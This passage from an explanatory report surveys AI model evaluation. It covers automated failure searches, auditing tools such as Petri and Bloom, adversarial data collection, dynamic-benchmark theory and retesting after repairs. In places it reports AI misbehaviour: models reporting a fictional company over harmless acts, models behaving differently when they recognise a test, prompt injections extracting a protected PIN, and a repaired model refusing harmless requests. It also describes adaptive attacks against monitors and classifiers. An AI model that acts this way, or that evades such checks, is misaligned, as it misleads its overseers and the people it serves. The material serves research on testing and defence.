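The grouping results are harder to judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary benchmark questions produced about 240 grouped failures in four groups, while the search produced about the same number in nineteen groups. Huang and colleagues take the larger number of groups as evidence of more varied and finely distinguished weaknesses. Part of the difference may come from the local mode, since small variations on one question form a tight group. The program also left 37% of Llama 3.1 8B's failures and 50.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ungrouped.

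In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers. If it was wrong about a subject, it could put a wrong answer in the key and then mark the tested model down for giving a different one. Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed the quality of the questions and the judging.

### Tuning a test to a chosen difficulty

A test so hard that every model scores zero separates them no better than one on which they all score 100%. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents BeTaL, a system that searches for settings that produce a chosen level of difficulty. A person supplies a program that generates tasks and their correct answers, along with the settings that control it. One such program generates questions about where objects on a square board end up after being moved and rotated. Its settings include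 the size of the board and the number of moves.

A "designer" model reads the task description and picks the settings. The generator produces a small set of problems, the tested model attempts them, and the designer receives the resulting accuracy before picking again. After ten rounds, the system keeps the settings that brought measured accuracy closest to the target.

Dsouza and colleagues tried this with three designer models, three kinds of task and target accuracies of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. On larger sets of new problems, the average gap was between 5.0 and 13.2 points, depending on the task and designer. A random search that stored its better settings had gaps of 8.4 to 21.3 points.

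Dsouza and colleagues report a two- to fourfold improvement over the alternatives. Compared with this random search, however, the gap was only 1.1 to 2.8 times smaller, and the margins of error are wide because each experiment had three repetitions. The feedback does seem to matter. When GPT-5 chose settings for the board task without seeing any results, it missed the target by 45 points on average, while random settings missed by 25.

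The system needs a generator that produces tests with answers a program can check. This approach works better for arithmetic or airline bookings than for the clinic's messages, where two nurses may disagree about the right answer.

### Confirming that a question is hard

Since a model's answers vary by chance, a search can mistake bad luck for a weakness. Suppose a model gets questions from each of 1,000 templates wrong half the time, and a tester tries each template five times. The model will get all five questions wrong on about 31 templates by chance (1,000 × 0.5⁵). A search that keeps the worst cases will keep these templates, even though they are no harder for the model than the others.

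*QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) divides repeated trials unevenly among templates. Its program calculates a confidence interval for each template's true failure rate. It runs most of its trials on templates that look hardest or whose intervals still include very high failure rates, and it regularly adds new templates. Once the lower end of a template's interval passes a threshold, such as 90%, the program certifies the template as hard and uses the remaining trials on others.

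The researchers gave the program 20,000 calls to GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on each of three benchmarks, then retested the highest-ranked templates. On two sets of generated reasoning problems, the ten hardest templates the program found had failure rates above 99%. Templates that looked hardest after uniform sampling with the same number of calls averaged below 98%. The difference was modest, but uniform sampling also picked some templates that were much easier when retested.

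Certification removes random noise but not systematic mistakes. If a generator produces the same wrong answer every time, a good model will disagree with it every time, and the template will still be certified. The confidence intervals also apply only to individual templates. Zhou and colleagues develop error guarantees for audits in which the tester may change subgroups and stop at any point.

What the program finds also depends on how it defines "hard". On DyVal, a set of problems built from chains of calculations, a plain search for high error rates mostly returned chains seven to ten steps deep. Lundy and colleagues then divided the error rate by a measure of complexity:

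weighted error = error rate / log₂(branches^depth)

With two branches per step, a 99% error rate at depth ten gives 0.99 / 10, or about 0.10. A 90% error rate at depth two gives 0.90 / 2 = 0.45, so the simpler problem ranks higher. Of the top 100 templates under this measure, 89 were two or three steps deep, and only six were also in the top 100 by error rate alone. A developer may well learn more from a model's failures on short problems, since long chains give the model more chances to make a mistake.

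Searches also tend to return near-duplicates. On DyVal, one run certified 81 templates, all arithmetic. When the researchers penalised templates similar to those already certified, the total fell to 46, but six of these involved linear equations, a weakness the first run had missed.

### Searching for a plausible crash

In a driving simulator, an automated search can easily cause a crash by making a pedestrian leap in front of the car. Engineers learn little from this because they need to know which crashes could happen in ordinary traffic.

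Adaptive stress testing deals with this by scoring how likely each event is. Lee and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 for systems that prevent aircraft collisions, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied it to a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). At each moment, the search program chooses small disturbances, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in the car's sensors. In simplified form, it tries to maximise

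log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T) − penalty

where p(x_t) is the probability of the disturbance at time t. If the run ends in a crash, there is no penalty. Otherwise there is a large one, which grows with the distance between the car and the pedestrian. The distance tells the program whether it is getting closer to a crash even before it has found one.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence of events that ends in a crash gets the best score. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, one that is z standard deviations from the average lowers the score by z²/2. A single disturbance of four standard deviations lowers it by 8, while four disturbances of one standard deviation lower it by 2 in total, which makes them about 400 times as likely. The program therefore gives a higher score to a crash in which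 a pedestrian walks slightly faster than usual for several moments than to one in which the pedestrian suddenly jumps.

Koren and colleagues compared two search methods, a tree search like ProbeLLM's and a neural network trained to choose the disturbances. The network found likelier crashes with fewer simulator runs. But both methods depend on the simulator and on the probability someone assigned to each disturbance. If real pedestrians hesitate more often than simulated ones, the search will underestimate the probability of crashes caused by hesitation.

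In 2019, Corso, Du and colleagues also reported that the method tended to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and that it kept finding the same kinds. After they added knowledge about driving to the score, the search found a wider range of crashes and more that engineers could use.

### Auditing agents and judge models

A conversation with an AI agent has no distance to measure and often no single right answer. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, released in October 2025, uses language models for most of the work. A researcher writes a few sentences describing a situation to explore. An "auditor" model then plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. It adapts to the replies and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the finished transcripts for several kinds of concerning behaviour,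 and people read those with the worst scores.

Anthropic first tried the tool on 14 models with 111 such descriptions. In one series of tests, the model worked inside a fictional company and discovered apparent wrongdoing. Some models tried to report the company even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Changing one detail, as in a contrast set, showed that the models were reacting partly to how the situation looked.

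Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often one behaviour occurs, whereas Petri explores many behaviours. A researcher describes the behaviour, and language models work out what would count as an example, invent scenarios, act them out with the tested model and score the results. Every run can use new scenarios, so developers can't train a model on them beforehand. Results from different runs are comparable only if researchers keep the description and other settings the same.

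Both tools rely on a judge model, which can be wrong. Zheng and colleagues found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023) that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between two answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also found that judges could favour an answer because it was longer or because of the order in which the answers were presented.

Even a fairly accurate judge produces many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour occurs in 50 of 1,000 conversations, a judge that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 45 real cases and about 48 false ones. If the auditor then builds on the conversations that scored worst, it may learn to produce ones that the judge wrongly flags.

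To choose a judge for Bloom, researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the scores from eleven models with their own. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the transcripts. This supports using Opus 4.1 to decide which transcripts people should read first, but it doesn't show how many false alarms to expect among thousands of mostly harmless conversations.

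### Scenarios that look like tests

Invented scenarios often contain clues that they are invented. A fictional company may have only three employees, or an email revealing a crime may arrive just when the agent could act on it. If a model behaves better when it detects such clues, the search may miss a problem because it discards scenarios that produce good behaviour.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. Given one random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher estimate 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both recognised tests more easily when these involved agents using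 tools, a kind of scenario that Petri's auditor often invents.

The models in this experiment were asked to look for tests, so the results don't show that models do so unprompted or that recognising a test changes their behaviour. In their 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers examined the effect on behaviour more directly by suppressing patterns inside the model that they associated with recognising a test. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often. A new version of Petri, released in January 2026, checks the auditor's messages for realism before the tested model receives them. This can remove obvious clues, but a language model judges what looks real, and the tested model may notice something the check missed.

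## Training on the failures found, round after round

Once two nurses have confirmed that the clinic's model wrongly marked a relative's message "can wait", the developers can add similar messages to the training data and search for failures again. How much the model improves depends on which messages they test it on. It may become harder for the same testers to fool without getting better at handling the clinic's ordinary mail, let alone mail from another hospital.

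In Adversarial NLI, writers fooled the later models less often, but those models had also trained on more data, and ordinary examples might have helped them just as much. A fair comparison of adversarial and ordinary examples needs a second group of people who write about the same material without trying to fool a model.

### One round with a comparison group

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran this comparison on reading comprehension questions in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to write questions that BERT would answer incorrectly, another did the same for ELECTRA, a language model of similar size, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three worked on the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers earned 75 cents for five questions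 about a passage, and those working against a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. If three of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, those three went into the first set, three chosen at random from the same five went into the second, and three from the group without a model went into the third.

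The table shows RoBERTa's scores after training on each set, averaged over ten training runs. A score is the percentage of questions where the model's answer matched the expected answer word for word.

| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random selection from the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the AI, questions written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
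| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA (web search results) | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

Training on adversarial questions helped on tests that people had also written to fool a model, including DROP and *Beat the AI*. On most other tests, training on ordinary questions worked better. For BERT, ordinary questions had a statistically significant advantage on nine of twelve outside datasets, and the advantage exceeded ten points on six.

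The writers' incentives probably explain part of this. As in *Beat the AI*, people who were trying to fool a model asked about dates less often. Among 1,130 questions sampled from each group, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Here the loss of coverage affects what the model learns as well as what a test measures.

Training on a random selection of the adversarial writers' questions (the middle column) usually worked better than training only on the ones that fooled the model. Developers who keep only the confirmed failures therefore throw away useful training data.

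Researchers can also add the new questions to existing data instead of training on them alone. When Kaushik and colleagues added them to 23,100 older questions, the disadvantage of adversarial data shrank but did not disappear. On SearchQA, BERT scored 11.3 when trained on the older questions alone, 8.7 when questions that had fooled it were added, and 13.6 when ordinary questions were added instead.

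### Twenty rounds

In that study the model never changed, so the writers had no reason to look for new weaknesses. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that adversarial data would show its value only after many rounds. Collecting data for years was impractical, so they made the task smaller. Their workers wrote claims about only ten paragraphs from old books on science, history and other subjects. With hundreds of claims about each paragraph, a model could improve quickly from one round to the next. The researchers also reduced natural language inference to two labels, which mark whether or not the claim definitely follows from the passage.

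They compared three ways of collecting claims:

- **No model:** workers wrote claims without seeing any predictions.
- **Static model:** workers tried to fool a copy of RoBERTa that had already trained on three large inference datasets. The copy stayed the same in all rounds.
- **Dynamic model:** workers began with the same copy of RoBERTa, but after each round the researchers trained it further on everything this group had written so far.

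Each group wrote 550 claims per round, or 11,000 in total, and a round took about a day. Nobody could work in more than one group. At least three other people labelled each claim without seeing the writer's label. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and the researchers kept the claim only if four of the five agreed. This left 7,684 claims from the group without a model, 7,102 from the static group and 6,911 from the dynamic group.

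For the test, the researchers wanted difficult claims that nobody had written to fool a model. Three of them wrote 680 claims and five other specialists wrote 320, all about the same ten paragraphs. Fifteen crowdworkers then labelled each claim, and the team removed the 21 claims that nine or fewer labelled correctly. People labelled the rest correctly 93.2% of the time.

For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary claims was the most accurate. Its progress then slowed while the other two continued to improve. After round 20, the model trained on dynamic adversarial claims was right on 84.4% of the test. Its 15.6% error rate was 26% lower than that of the model trained on ordinary claims, which implies an error rate of about 21% for the latter (15.6 / 0.74). The model trained on the static group's claims came between them, and all three differences were statistically significant.

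The kinds of claims workers wrote may explain this result. In round 20, one worker without a model wrote that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A worker facing the updated model wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts, which takes some counting to check, and the model got it wrong. Claims from the dynamic group, which faced the updated model, were longer on average (12.1 words, compared with 10.1), more varied, and harder to label without the passages. A model that saw only the claims guessed the right label for 69.7% of the dynamic ones and 75.4% of the ordinary ones.

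The gain also appeared with a newer model, ALBERT. When the researchers trained it on each collection, its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary claims, 84.6% with static adversarial claims and 85.8% with dynamic ones. The gap between the best and worst collections was smaller than for RoBERTa, so part of the benefit may depend on training the same model that the writers had tried to fool.

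Each adversarial claim cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial collection cheaper for a given accuracy, because extra ordinary claims added little after the early rounds. A developer who can pay for only a few rounds would do better with ordinary data.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kaushik and colleagues collected only about three training questions per passage, whereas Wallace and colleagues ended up with about 700 claims per passage. Models trained on ordinary data also did better in the early rounds of the longer experiment. Twenty rounds improved Wallace and colleagues' model on new claims about the ten passages used in training, but on two inference tests unrelated to those passages, all three of their final models scored about the same as the original RoBERTa, which had seen none of the new claims.

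### Failures that must not happen

For some systems, average accuracy matters less than how long a determined person needs to cause a serious failure. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues measured this time at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They built a system that continues stories and should never describe an injury. One model suggested continuations, and a second model, the classifier, rejected those in which someone was harmed.

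In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, contractors looked for descriptions of injuries that the classifier would let through, sometimes with software that helped them rewrite a passage. The researchers trained new versions of the classifier on a growing collection of these attacks. With the software, the average time to find a failure rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final version. Without it, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes, a factor of 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The abstract in the conference proceedings instead gives a threefold increase without the software, which is also within that interval.

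An ordinary test could not have revealed this improvement. The researchers collected 100,033 new continuations without looking for difficult ones, and 2,447 of them described an injury. Every version of the classifier, including the original, missed two or three of these, or about one in a thousand. With so few misses, even a test this large could not rank the versions. A contractor could still find a failure in the best version in less than half an hour.

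The researchers also checked whether training had merely replaced old weaknesses with new ones. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start. The final classifier's failures also looked milder. One of the worst in a sample of ten against the original classifier involved a character losing their only hand, while the worst in the sample against the final version only implied that a character's father had died in the past.

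But when members of the research team attacked the system themselves using different approaches, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had. The doubled search time therefore applies only to the contractors and the methods they knew. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team recalls that it had originally hoped for a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury, but it did not achieve this.

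The models in all three experiments were small by current standards, with a few hundred million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and each had one narrow task. The results do not show how much a current language model, which handles thousands of tasks, would gain from the same procedure.

### Three models that never repeat an error

Experiments can't show what would happen if the rounds went on indefinitely. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analysed this mathematically. They write D for the distribution of inputs on which the system should eventually work, and D₀ for the data that developers have at the start. In round t, developers train a classifier h_t on the current data D_t. Annotators then find the classifier's failures, and D̄_t stands for these failures in the proportions in which they occur in D. The developers mix everything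 in equal parts to get the next training data:

D_{t+1} = mix(D₀, D̄₀, D̄₁, …, D̄_t)

After the first round, half of the training data is the original data and half is the first model's failures, however rare those failures are in the original data. After the second round, the original data, the first model's failures and the second model's failures each make up a third. At the end, the models from all rounds decide on each input by majority vote.

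Suppose first that training is perfect, so that a model is right on everything in its training data. Take ten equally common inputs, of which the developers start with four:

| Model | Inputs in its training data | Inputs it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| h₀ | 1 to 4 | 5, 6 and 7 |
| h₁ | 1 to 7 | 8 and 9 |
| h₂ | 1 to 9 | 10 |

The first model happens to guess inputs 8, 9 and 10 correctly, so the annotators do not return them. The second model has learned inputs 5, 6 and 7 but guesses wrong on 8 and 9. The three models are right on 70%, 80% and 90% of the ten inputs. No two models are wrong on the same input, so their majority vote is right on all ten.

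This works for any number of inputs, because a perfectly trained model cannot repeat an error that annotators have already returned, so no two models share one. The result applies to the vote, however, and the latest model can still be wrong on its own, as h₂ is on input 10.

### When training leaves some errors

Real models also make errors on their training data. Let e be the highest error rate of any model on its own training data, and assume that the original data D₀ is representative of D. The vote can fail only where at least two of the three models are wrong, so the calculation puts an upper bound on how much their errors overlap.

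The first model is wrong on at most a share e of all inputs. The second trains on data in which half the examples are the first model's failures, and it is wrong on at most a share e of such data. Even if all its errors were on those failures, it would get at most a share 2e of them wrong. Both models are therefore wrong on at most e × 2e = 2e² of all inputs.

By the same reasoning, the second model is wrong on at most 2e of all inputs. The third model's training data has three parts, and it is wrong on at most 3e of each. It shares at most e × 3e = 3e² with the first model and 2e × 3e = 6e² with the second. Adding the three overlaps gives

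error of the vote ≤ 2e² + 3e² + 6e² = 11e²

Mathematicians write this as O(e²), which means at most a fixed multiple of e². If e is 1%, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of inputs, about a ninth of the limit for the first model alone. If e is 5%, the limit is 2.75%. Above about 9% (1/11), the calculation no longer guarantees any improvement.

If the original data is not representative, the limit becomes 11e² + 8ed, where d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the pair disagrees on D₀ and how often it disagrees on D. With e at 1% and d at 10%, the limit is 0.11% + 0.8% = 0.91%, and almost all of the guaranteed benefit is gone.

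### Forgetting

Shirali and colleagues prove that more rounds do not always bring the ideal reduction in error, to e³, then e⁴ and so on. For any number of rounds from three up, and any weighting of the data and the votes, there are cases in which the vote is wrong on at least e²/8 of the inputs.

As an example of their construction, suppose e is 10% and there are 800 equally common inputs. Each of the first twenty models gets twenty inputs wrong. Nineteen of these errors are unique to that model, and the other is shared by all twenty. The annotators find the shared error every time, but it is only one of twenty failures in each batch. It therefore never makes up more than 5% of the training data, and a model that is allowed to be wrong on 10% of its data can keep making it.

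By the time developers train the twenty-first model, the first model's failures make up less than 5% of the data. The new model can repeat all twenty of them and still be wrong on less than 10% of its training data. Later models can repeat other old errors in the same way, so the process can continue forever without anyone correcting the shared input. That input is 0.125% of the total, which equals e²/8 when e is 10%.

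A model trained on successive batches of failures can start getting the older ones wrong again. Shirali and colleagues describe this as a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier knowledge as it learns new material. Each new batch makes the older failures a smaller share of the training data, until getting them wrong has little effect on the model's overall error.

The upper and lower limits are both multiples of e², but the upper limit of 11e² is 88 times the lower limit of e²/8. Rounds after the third may therefore still reduce the error a lot, though this isn't guaranteed, and in the worst case they can't reduce it below the lower limit.

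### Wrong labels

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. Suppose instead that the labels on 5% of the inputs are random, perhaps because annotators can't agree, and that e is 1%. No model can predict a random choice between two labels, so the first model will get about half of these inputs wrong, or 2.5% of the total. Its errors on the other inputs add at most another 1% of the total. Inputs with random labels then make up at least 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%, of its apparent failures.

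In the next round, half of the training data comes from these failures. The share of inputs with random labels rises from 5% to at least

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 71% ≈ 38%

The model now learns nothing from more than a third of the new training data. Shirali and colleagues prove that this share stays substantial for more rounds when the ratio of label noise to e is higher. A better training method lowers e, so it makes the problem last longer.

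Wallace and colleagues removed many such disputed cases before training by checking the labels. They discarded 37% of the dynamic group's claims and 30% of the ordinary ones.

### A second level of voting

Shirali and colleagues also propose a design that can get below e². Developers run three rounds as before and combine the three models into one voting group. Annotators then look for inputs that the whole group gets wrong. The developers add these failures to the original data and start another three rounds, which produce a second group. They repeat this for a third group, and the three groups vote. The nine rounds of annotation run in sequence because groups trained separately might share the same weaknesses.

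With representative starting data, the error of the final vote is at most 543e³. Each model in the second group can still be wrong on a small multiple of e, as a fraction of the first group's failures, and the group as a whole can be wrong on a fraction of up to 9e. Multiplying the first group's error of 11e² by 9e gives a multiple of e³, rather than the e⁴ that squaring the first group's error would give. Shirali and colleagues prove that the error can be as high as e³/2.

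The large constant limits the practical value of this result. If e is 1%, the guaranteed maximum falls from 0.11% for three rounds to about 0.05% for nine. If e is 5%, it rises from 2.75% for three rounds to 6.8% for nine. Nine rounds give a better guarantee than three only when e is below about 2%.

In principle, developers could avoid the limit with boosting, an established technique that gives each input more weight when the combined model does badly on it. The error then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But setting the weights exactly requires a sum over all possible inputs, which is infeasible for a task like reading messages.

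### Simulated rounds

A worst case might never occur in practice, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the simple design on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, and on part of SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. They first trained a model on each dataset and kept only the examples it got right, so that a model of that kind could reach zero error. They then trained a series of new models, giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones had got wrong. No human annotators took part, since the program could look up every failure.

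The researchers repeated the whole series 100 times for the images and 50 times for the sentences. The average error of the vote did not reach zero in either case, however long the series ran. Series that did well early tended to stay ahead, and more rounds did not fix the others.

They also measured how closely each series resembled the worst case in their proof, in which models share one small group of errors. On the images, this resemblance after four rounds predicted the final error (a correlation of 0.46), while the vote's error at that point did not. On the sentences, the correlation after six rounds was 0.68. The same kind of overlap therefore seems to arise without anyone constructing it. However, the networks in these simulations had only 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and a larger network might retain old examples better.

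### Twenty useful rounds and a stall after three

Wallace and colleagues saw improvement well after the third round. This appears to conflict with the theory, but the two studies differ in almost everything that determines when progress stops.

| | Shirali and colleagues' theory | Wallace and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What a round adds | All of the model's failures, in their natural proportions | About 350 verified claims, including many that did not fool the model |
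| Error left by training | At most e in every round | Not fixed in advance |
| Final system | A vote among the models from all rounds | One model trained on all the claims so far |
| Target | All inputs in D, which annotators can search | Experts' claims about the same ten paragraphs |

The amount of information gained per round matters most. In the theory, annotators find everything the model gets wrong before the next round begins. A few hundred claims about ten paragraphs can reveal only a small sample of the possible errors, so the experiment's twenty rounds together may have revealed less than one round would in the theory. Much of the progress in later rounds probably came from adding to this sample.

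The experiment's final error, 15.6%, was also far above the theoretical minimum. That figure comes from the test, whereas e refers to the training data, but suppose for illustration that e was 15%. The upper limit after three rounds, 11e², would then be about 25%, and the lower limit, e²/8, about 0.3%. An improvement from 21% to 15.6% is consistent with both limits.

Shirali and colleagues deliberately assume ideal annotators, because a process that can stall even with perfect annotators can also stall with ordinary ones. Real writers miss some failures and write too many examples of others, as the missing "when" questions show. The guarantee of progress in the first three rounds depends on ideal annotators, so it is less certain with real ones. It therefore doesn't conflict with the early rounds in which adversarial data did worse than ordinary data.

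Neither study gives much reason to expect that training on failures will help with inputs unlike those that annotators search. The theory requires failures drawn from the target distribution. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, workers wrote questions about Wikipedia text, and the tests on which adversarial training did worse included news articles and web search results.

Wallace and colleagues stopped their long experiment after 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation claims was levelling off. Their best model was still almost nine points below human accuracy. They don't establish whether forgetting caused the plateau. Developers who reach a similar plateau can use their regression suite to check for forgetting. If the latest model gets many of the oldest failures wrong again, they can give similar examples more weight in training before they pay for another search.

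## Testing again after a repair

Suppose the clinic's retrained model now handles all fifteen old failures correctly. The fault may be gone, or the model may have learned only to recognise messages that closely resemble those fifteen. The repair may also have damaged something that used to work. A retest needs separate test cases for each of these two problems.

### Fixed lists and testers who adapt

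The easiest retest is to run the old failures again, but testers chose those inputs to exploit the old version's weaknesses. If the new version simply marks every message containing "my father" or "my mother" as urgent, it may pass the whole list. In an adaptive retest, people see the new version's answers and change their inputs in response. They would soon try "Dad", "my husband" or "the lady next door" and find the fault again.

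A defence that stops known attacks can still fail against attacks adapted to it. Researchers learned this from image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine newly published defences. Seven relied on obscuring the gradient, which standard attack programs use to decide which pixels to change. Attacks adapted to these seven defences broke six completely and one partly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported a similar result for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Defences with near-perfect results on fixed lists of attacks failed when testers adapted their attacks to them.

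In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of retest after a repair at OpenAI. The repair addressed the fact that language models sometimes follow the wrong instructions. For example, a company may tell a model never to reveal a PIN, and a user may then get the model to reveal it. The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a small model, to put the instructions of the system's operator above those of users, and both above any text it reads through its tools. During training, a second model wrote attacks against the current version, and short programs checked the replies.

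One fixed test used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email. The share the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%, which taken alone would suggest a complete repair.

For the adaptive test, 127 people in the United States attacked the model on the kinds of task used in its training, refining their attacks through repeated attempts. Each person received ten assignments, each pairing a version of the model with one of 19 types of task. The prize for each pairing was $30 for every person assigned to it, usually $510 in total, and those who succeeded split the money. Winners therefore earned more on difficult tasks, and nobody gained by sharing a working attack.

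| System | Average attempts per task | Success rate per attempt | Tasks with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

The training helped, but people still broke the repaired model on about one task in nine. That figure and the perfect score on prompt injections come from different tasks, so adaptation isn't the only reason they differ.

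The monitor in the last row is a second copy of the model that checks each reply. With about 270 tasks per system, its further improvement of 4.6 points is within the range expected from chance. However, when the researchers trained an attacking model against the repaired one, the attacker's success rate rose more slowly with the monitor in place, which is other evidence that the monitor helps. A developer who relied on the results from fixed attacks might have removed the monitor, because in those results the repaired model seemed to gain little benefit from it for the capability it lost.

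### The number of attempts

A success rate per task means little without the number of attempts behind it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With the per-attempt rates above, the formula gives:

| Attempts allowed | Before training (p = 1.5%) | After training (p = 0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
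| 10 | 14% | 4% |
| 52 | 54% | 19% |
| 100 | 78% | 33% |
| 300 | 99% | 70% |

By this calculation, an attacker needs 46 attempts for an even chance of breaking the original model and 173 for the repaired one. A tester would rarely break the repaired model in ten attempts but would usually succeed in 300. The comparison between 36.2% and 11.7% may understate the improvement, because people made more attempts on the repaired model.

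Using the average number of attempts for each version, the formula predicts success on 39.1% of tasks before training and 18.9% after, but the observed rates were 36.2% and 11.7%. One reason for the difference is that the formula assumes every task is equally difficult. *The Retry Tax* (2026) gives an example in which each attempt has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Two attempts succeed on 59% of these tasks, compared with 75% if every task had the average 50% chance. Most of the easy tasks succeed on the first attempt, so the second goes mainly to hard ones. The gap between the predicted and observed rates is wider after training, which would fit a repair that closed most weaknesses almost completely and left a few open.

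The reported per-attempt rates of 1.5% and 0.4% are higher than the 1.1% and 0.22% obtained by dividing the share of successful tasks by the average number of attempts. The reported rates may be averages across tasks, which would give quick successes more weight, or they may include repeated successes on the same task. With the lower rates, the formula predicts 30.5% and 11.1%, slightly below the observed results. The formula therefore shows how much the number of attempts matters, but it doesn't precisely predict how many tasks people will break.

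Extra attempts also bring smaller returns when tasks differ in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives how quickly returns shrink when the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts, k, is large, the share of tasks without a success is roughly proportional to k^(−α), where a smaller α means more very hard tasks. If α is 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts. A developer who extrapolates from 50 attempts to 5,000 with the simple formula could greatly overestimate how many tasks will eventually fail.

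### New errors after a repair

A repair can make a model resist attacks by refusing too much. Guo and colleagues included training exercises in which the model had to answer harmless requests that looked forbidden. When they left these out, resistance to attacks rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A retest consisting only of attacks would have favoured the worse version. Even with the exercises, the repair made the model slightly worse in ordinary conversations, where GPT-5-Mini's replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 71% of the time before training and 66% after.

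Overall accuracy can hide such damage because repaired errors offset new ones. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term negative flip for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

NFR = (cases right before and wrong now) / (all cases)

Suppose the clinic tests both versions on the same 1,000 messages. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, while 4% of the messages flip from right to wrong:

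| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The repair corrected 60 errors and introduced 40, a net reduction of 20. Half of the new version's errors are on messages that the old one handled correctly. Nurses who have learned to double-check the kinds of messages the old version often got wrong may not look for errors in these.

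Retraining a model can by itself cause flips. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image network that differed only in their random starting points. Both were right on 78.3% of the images, but they differed on 10.4%. If half of these differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% without changing accuracy.

Developers can reduce the negative flip rate by training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on cases the old one got right. In another of the team's experiments, this lowered it from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%.

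The same problem affects language models. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates of small open models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On one set of short programming tasks, each updated model still failed between 17 and 40 tasks that the old version had solved. They looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would identify these failures without an answer key, but none worked for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This can make results worse, because the old model gets some of those requests wrong that the new one would have gotten right.

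Sheng and Lu divide by the number of cases the old model got right, so by their definition the clinic's rate would be 40/900, or 4.4%. Rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same denominator.

A model that chooses its words partly at random can also appear to flip when nothing has changed. If it has a 90% chance of being right on each message, two runs of the same version will show an apparent negative flip on 9% of messages (0.9 × 0.1). Developers can measure this effect by running the old version twice before comparing it with the new one.

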